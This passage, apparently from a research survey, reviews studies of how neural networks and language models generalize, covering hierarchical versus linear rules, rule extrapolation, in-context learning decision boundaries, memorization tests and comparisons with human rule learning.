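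| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, attention based on location | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network, attention based on content | 64% | 0% |
| Tree-structured network, correct parse trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-structured network, incorrect parse trees | 5% | 7% |

The GRU is a close relative of the LSTM, and engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. They differ on questions partly because a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM's memory has no limit, which makes counting positions easier. Adding such a limit to an LSTM with location-based attention raised its score from 5% to 43%.

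Neither the GRU nor the simple recurrent network has a general preference for hierarchy, since both followed the linear rule on tense. Only a network built around the correct tree for each sentence preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks. The others could also learn the hierarchical rule. When the training questions fit only one rule, a GRU without attention learned to choose the right first word every time, whichever rule it was.

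These results don't fit well with Li and colleagues' comparison of transformers and LSTMs on brackets. All their LSTMs scored above 60% when judged by the nesting rule, and the paper describes LSTMs as intrinsically hierarchical, citing McCoy and colleagues among others. But on both of McCoy and colleagues' tasks, standard LSTMs overwhelmingly followed the linear rule, so the LSTMs' bias toward nesting may be specific to the bracket task. The LSTMs in the bracket experiment were also larger, with about 250,000 parameters compared with 153,000 for the largest transformers.

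### Training longer, and training on other sentences

Petty and Frank (2021) reported in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* that transformers also strongly preferred linear rules. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attribute this result largely to early stopping, the common practice of ending training once in-distribution accuracy stops improving. When they trained far longer, average accuracy on the OOD questions rose from under 40% to just under 90%. In-distribution accuracy did not reflect this change, so using it to decide when to stop had hidden the hierarchical rule.

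Networks of medium depth learned the hierarchical rule most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did. This resembles the bracket result, where two-layer networks favoured nesting more than those with one or three layers. Murty and colleagues also looked for internal signs of the rule. The size of the weights and the concentration of attention increased at every depth and did not predict which networks generalized well. A measure of how closely a network's computation resembles a tree was highest at the depth where networks generalized best.

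In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) changed the training data instead. The networks learned to form questions from examples that fit both rules, and also practised copying statements, some of which had a clause between subject and verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Copying a statement requires the network to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject, though it doesn't teach the network how to form a question.

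All the networks had perfect in-distribution accuracy. Without copied statements of this kind, none of the 50 random seeds led to the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were of this kind, the networks strongly favoured it. With a mixture, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule and others on the linear one, ending at either 0% or 100% OOD accuracy. In many other runs, OOD accuracy kept swinging up and down during training.

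The variety of sentence structures in the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five, the networks handled those structures correctly but couldn't extend the rule to new ones. With about five to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

Qin and colleagues report that *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers generalize hierarchically only when trained to predict every next word. This limits which language-model results carry over to classifiers, because a bracket classifier receives one true-or-false label per string, whereas a language model learns from every word, including those in sentences it merely copies. A result about longer training or richer sentences may depend on that extra information.

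In a revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues applied their prediction method to 79 transformers that were trained to form questions and differed essentially only in random seed. They looked for attention heads that concentrate on the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% followed the hierarchical rule on most out-of-distribution sentences. Their figures imply that about 40% of the networks without one did too, as did about 67% of all 79, so finding such a head is only modest evidence that a network will follow the rule.

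The likely reason is that the main auxiliary in the ordinary sentences is always also the first one, so the same head could serve either rule. A head that tracks bracket violations, by contrast, would not help a network that only counts. Disabling the heads in the question-forming networks changed OOD accuracy by less than a percentage point.

### Continuing a string that already breaks a rule

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) compared architectures on artificial languages, each defined by two rules. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The researchers gave trained networks prompts that already broke one rule, such as "bbaab", and checked whether the continuation kept the other. No continuation of "bbaab" can fix the order, but adding one "a" makes the numbers equal.

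| Rule that the continuation can still keep | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| An even number of a's, after a stretch of b's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| Square brackets paired and nested | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
| Square brackets paired, in any order | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

No architecture was best at everything. The transformer kept the even-number rule in only 16% of ordinary strings, so its 7% isn't evidence about extrapolation. All three architectures followed the equal-numbers rule perfectly in distribution, so the gap between 66% and 30% reflects different biases.

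These scores don't directly show a classifier's decision boundary, because a language model has to continue an invalid string, whereas a classifier can reject it. Suppose a network has learned that a valid string needs both the right order and equal numbers of each letter. As a classifier, it would reject "bbaab" with any ending, but as a generator it might still balance the letters. Mészáros and colleagues would count that balancing as success, but a classifier that accepted strings just because their letter counts matched would score 0% on Li and colleagues' scale.

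### Text on the scale of a childhood

Artificial sentences make the rules easy to control, but real text contains many other clues. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million words, roughly what a child or young teenager has heard and read. For the results below, they removed sentences that directly show which auxiliary to move from the training text. They presented pairs such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" and recorded how often a model assigned the grammatical one a higher probability (guessing would give 50%).

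| Training text | Transformer | LSTM | 5-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 55.7% | 53.4% | 60.7% |
| 30 million words | 54.7% | 50.6% | 56.8% |
| 50 million words | 53.8% | 45.8% | 56.9% |

Yang and colleagues take the transformers' above-chance scores on this and three other constructions as a sign that the models extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence. For questions, the 5-gram scores in the last column undermine this interpretation. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four and doesn't represent sentence structure, yet it beat the transformer at all three sizes. The two sentences in a pair also differ in their short word sequences, such as "book leave" and "book will leave", and this difference can be enough to determine which sentence a model prefers. When the researchers restored the direct examples, the transformers beat the 5-gram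 model at these sizes, but by at most four points.

Training on much more text does help. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes, chose the grammatical question 78.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every construction in the benchmark. But a high score on a forced choice between two sentences can't show which rule a model uses unless the pairs also exclude local cues.

Yang and colleagues also tried to give small transformers a preference for hierarchy before they saw any English. One method was to train them on strings of several kinds of bracket, in which every bracket has a partner but pairs may cross. Like their other methods, this improved general grammatical ability, but it didn't consistently help with questions and the other constructions in the benchmark.

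## Language models that classify from examples in the prompt

Training a language model on brackets before English is an attempt to change how it learns from text. Once trained, the model can also learn in a second way, from labelled examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt lists a few e-mails, each followed by "junk" or "good", and ends with a new e-mail. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the experimenter can take whichever label is more probable as the model's answer:

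predicted label = the y that maximizes P(y | examples, new input)

A language model can classify new inputs using labeled examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Changing the examples changes the classifier, although the model's weights stay the same. Researchers can therefore test both how a model learns from training and how it learns from a prompt. These two ways of learning can have different inductive biases because the model's ability to learn from a prompt is itself a result of its earlier training.

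### The missing combination, in weights and in context

Chan and colleagues gave small transformers a partial-exposure test, which leaves out one combination of discriminant and distractor. The transformers followed the rule when they learned from training and relied on similarity when they learned from the prompt. Each object was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature. The network read 12 labelled objects and then had to label a thirteenth.

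To teach the task through the weights, Chan and colleagues kept each object's label fixed throughout training and made the 12 labelled objects uninformative. To teach it through the prompt, they first trained the network on sequences with three kinds of object, each shown four times, and reassigned the labels at random for every sequence. The network could find the right label only by using the examples. The test prompts also included a third label with its own examples. A network that guessed at random would sometimes have chosen this label, so an even split between the other two suggested that the network was relying on similarity rather than guessing.

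This preparatory training may have favoured exemplars, although Chan and colleagues argue that it favoured neither rules nor exemplars. The object to be labelled always matched one of the three kinds on both features, so comparing whole objects always worked, whereas comparing a single feature fails whenever two kinds share its value. When the researchers instead trained the network on partial-exposure prompts whose correct answer followed the rule, it applied the rule to new prompts as well. The bias of the in-context learner therefore depends on which prompts the network was trained on.

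They also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, pretrained on web text. In one prompt, a red triangle is "hib", a blue square is "fep" and a red square is "hib", with each statement repeated six times in random order. The model is then asked to label a blue triangle. Colour determines the label in these examples, so a model following that rule would answer "fep". The researchers also left out the red square to create a cue conflict and measure whether the model already preferred colour or shape. It preferred colour. When the prompt included the third object, the model became more likely to follow whichever feature determined the label, colour or shape. This shift was smaller in a model with 7 billion parameters and about zero in one with 1 billion.

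Label frequency could also explain the effect of model size. In the example prompts, the third object makes one label twice as common as the other, and the rule always gives the rarer label. If small models tend to repeat the more common label, this could hide some of their use of the rule. The same tendency would make the largest model's shift an underestimate.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that prompting had an advantage over fine-tuning. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same documents either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. In one test, the documents always gave a fictional celebrity's name before the description, and the model had to pick the name that fitted a description. It was almost always right with the documents in its prompt and almost always wrong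 after fine-tuning, because it chose other names that had appeared as answers during training. In another test, the model learned a made-up procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, with some combinations of its rules held out. Prompting again beat fine-tuning, especially with few examples.

This doesn't contradict the results from small transformers, because those networks had seen only artificial sequences, whereas Gemini had read a great deal of text, in which writers presumably restate many facts in both directions. Most of the tests also concern logical inference rather than classification, so they don't show where a decision boundary lies. Changing the training data can also remove the disadvantage of fine-tuning. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out inferences from the documents and added them to the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model often did better than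 the prompted one.

### Examples that fit two labels

A prompt has room for only a few examples, so it often leaves the task ambiguous. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) made the task ambiguous on purpose in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one experiment, eight positive film reviews had the label 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews had the label 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. How a model labels positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews shows which one it follows.

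They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: davinci, which was trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which was also trained to follow instructions. Both had a strong bias toward classifying by sentiment rather than by features such as topic, length or the presence of the word "food". Neither had a clear bias between a comment's toxicity and features such as the religion it mentioned.

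The two versions differed on natural language inference, where the intended feature is entailment. The table shows how often each version followed a rival feature when that feature and entailment implied different labels. The remaining answers followed entailment.

| Rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1% | 39.5% |
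| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks. If so, text-davinci-002 favoured entailment because it had been trained to judge entailment, and its bias is narrower than a general preference for meaning over surface features.

They then tried to steer the models towards the rival features. Averaged over all tasks, text-davinci-002 followed the rival feature 30.5% of the time. An instruction naming the rival feature raised this by 24.2 points, and label words that described it (such as "short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1) raised it by 24.4. A stock explanation after each example raised it the most, by 33.8 points. For davinci, label words and explanations also raised the average, but instructions lowered it by 2.4 points.

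The effects varied widely between features, which the averages do not show. Label words that named the genre led text-davinci-002 to classify texts as government or fiction 95.5% of the time. But label words and instructions each slightly reduced the model's use of word overlap.

More surprisingly, examples that favored word overlap over entailment did little to make the model use overlap. Si and colleagues replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that fit overlap but contradict entailment. Overlap then matched all 16 labels and entailment only eight, yet the model followed overlap just 51.9% of the time. This goes beyond an inductive bias, because the model kept using a hypothesis that half of its examples contradicted, which a classifier trained until it fits its examples can't do.

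Ambiguous examples still affect newer models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares prompts whose examples fit several rules with prompts whose examples point to one, in models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher when the examples pointed to one rule, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples went from two to eight. With ambiguous examples, though, an answer counted as an error may correctly apply another rule that fits.

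### Boundaries from labelled points

If the inputs are points in a plane, an experimenter can map a prompted classifier's boundary directly. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) did this in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They put up to 256 labelled points, written as pairs of numbers, in a prompt and asked for the labels of all 2,500 points of a grid, one at a time. They tested open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, such as Llama and Mistral, as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

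On two groups of points that a straight line can separate, classical learners produced clean regions, including a support vector machine, a small neural network, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour vote. All the language models produced fragmented regions, with islands of one label inside the other. Their accuracy barely reflected this fragmentation. On held-out points, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B improved with more examples about as fast as the support vector machine and the neural network. Larger language models were usually more accurate, but their regions were no smoother.

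Several changes that should be irrelevant altered the maps. Shuffling the same 32 examples moved Llama 3 8B's boundary, so the order of examples in a prompt can affect the result, much as the random seed does in training. Swapping the label names "Foo" and "Bar" changed which regions the models assigned to each class. Storing Llama 2 7B's weights with 4 bits instead of 8 changed labels where the model had given each class a probability close to 50%.

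Fine-tuning a model on the 128 points from its prompt didn't smooth its decision boundaries, but fine-tuning it on 1,000 other classification tasks did. Even when trained only on tasks with straight boundaries, Llama 3 8B drew smoother boundaries on curved tasks and on tasks with three or four classes. Small transformers trained from scratch on such tasks also drew smooth boundaries, so the fragmentation doesn't come from the transformer architecture itself. A more likely cause is that ordinary text gives a model little practice at separating points in a plane.

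A newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did better in Garnelo and Czarnecki's *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026). On each of 20 tasks with different boundaries, it received 60 labelled points and labelled a grid of 400. Its maps agreed up to 91.6% with those of classical learners that rely on nearby examples, such as a nearest-neighbour vote with few neighbours or a Gaussian process with a short lengthscale. Some of that agreement is expected, because any two accurate classifiers agree on most points. The improvement over the earlier maps may also have come partly from Opus labelling many grid points in one answer, which let it keep them consistent with one another.

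The resemblance to nearest neighbours disappeared in tables with more columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki took 31 datasets and replaced the columns in each with random mixtures of those columns, varying the number of mixtures. Of nine methods, only the language model became less accurate as the number of columns grew. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always predicting the most common class.

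Unreadable tables can't explain this. When one column simply contained the answer, the model found and copied it among as many as 60 others. The researchers also spread the two-dimensional tasks over up to 64 columns, which adds no new information, and accuracy still collapsed. None of 252 versions of classical learners matched more than 64.8% of the model's predictions on the wide tables, so its inductive bias there remains unidentified. The model's own explanations didn't help, because it either announced that it would guess or stated rules that its predictions did not follow. (It worked in a single pass without tools. With a code interpreter, it could have run a classical learner instead.)

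Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, also found that language models prompted to classify text behave somewhat more like a nearest-neighbour vote than like logistic regression. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 7B on six datasets, but each prompt contained the training examples most similar to the text being classified. When most of those examples share a label, the language model, the nearest-neighbour vote and logistic regression will usually all choose it, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a language model would classify a text unlike its examples.

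### People and models learning the same rules

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared language models with people on 112 rules about simple objects. Under one rule, for example, an object might be "wudsy" if it is blue or small, and under another, if it has the same shape as a yellow object nearby. People in an earlier study had looked at 25 sets of up to five objects and then saw the correct labels after each set. The models, which included GPT-4, Llama 2, Mixtral and Gemma, read the same objects as text, with the correct labels for all earlier sets.

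Accuracy on the last quarter of the objects was similar:

| Learner | Rules about the object alone | Rules that can involve other objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

The middle column is weak evidence that any learner had learned a rule. With three sizes, three colours and three shapes, there are only 27 kinds of object, and each list contained about 75 objects. If every kind is equally likely, about nine in ten objects in the last quarter of a list are of a kind the learner has already seen with its label. A learner that memorized those labels and guessed on the rest would score about 95% on that quarter.

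When GPT-4 also had to state its rule, its labels matched that rule 96.3% of the time, far more often than Opus's did on wide tables. But for rules about single objects, its final rule was equivalent to the true one only 44.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a statistical model built from logical operators. For "if it is a circle, it is blue", GPT-4 gave "rectangle or triangle". The two rules differ only on blue circles, so GPT-4's version still matched 93% of the labels. For rules that involved other objects, GPT-4 never found an equivalent and instead combined descriptions of objects it had seen. Nobody has comparable statements from people, so we can't tell from the similar accuracies whether people and GPT-4 learned similar rules.

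Models and people can also be compared on each answer they give as they learn. Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers, after which it accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects. Fine-tuning on the correct labels instead made it more accurate, but it then accounted for only 57.6%. The model fine-tuned on people's answers still fit their answers well on 20 rules left out of the fine-tuning, though these shared parts with the other rules. Fine-tuning barely changed its behaviour on two rules that depended on whether an object had the majority or the minority colour, a concept missing from the fine-tuning. So fine-tuning can make the errors of a model that learns from a prompt more like people's, but perhaps only on the kinds of rule it was trained on.

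### New to the prompt, or new to the model?

An experimenter who writes the prompt knows which combinations its examples leave out. But the model has also learned from its pretraining data, which outsiders usually can't inspect. A test input outside the support of the prompt may therefore be inside that of the pretraining data, and the model may label it correctly by recall instead of extrapolation.

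In Narnoli and Surdeanu's results, with a single example in the prompt, Qwen 7B classified the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2, a public dataset, with 94% accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92%. Copying the label of the nearest example gave 68%. One example can't teach a model the difference between positive and negative, and each model scored the same with 30 examples as with one. The models had already learned that difference, whether from these reviews or from others like them.

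Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for memorized datasets by removing every example of one class from the prompt and then asking for labels for that class. A learner that relies only on the prompt should get all of them wrong, as the classical methods did. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered almost all the original labels for two famous datasets, of iris flowers and breast tumours. Garnelo and Czarnecki take this as direct evidence of memorization. That is a likely explanation, but a model could also infer the missing label from how much the new rows differ from the labelled ones. If the prompt contains flowers labelled 0 and 1, then 2 is an obvious guess for a very different flower. Running the same test on newly invented data with equally distinct classes would separate the two explanations.

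Invented words keep out some prior knowledge, but a model can score poorly because the words are unfamiliar as well as because it fails to generalize. Lampinen and colleagues replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense in several of their tests. In preliminary experiments on the celebrity task, the prompted model did worse when the names were nonsense. Training a transformer from scratch gives full control over its data, but the results may not apply to large language models. When generalizing from prompts, Chan and colleagues' small transformers behaved differently from their largest language model.

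Comparing two prompts for the same model is more informative. The cue conflict that Chan and colleagues used as a baseline measures a preference for colour, whatever its source, and the change after adding a third object shows the effect of the new evidence. The source of the preference hardly matters for predicting a classifier's labels, but a claim that the model extrapolated requires knowing that it hadn't already learned the answer.

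Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model named in these studies, was at the frontier when Garnelo and Czarnecki tested it, but Anthropic has since released several successors. The experiments on missing combinations and ambiguous labels used much older models, and the maps from 2024 showed that a model's size is a poor predictor of its boundary. Finding out how a current model handles such cases requires rerunning the tests with examples written after its training data were collected.
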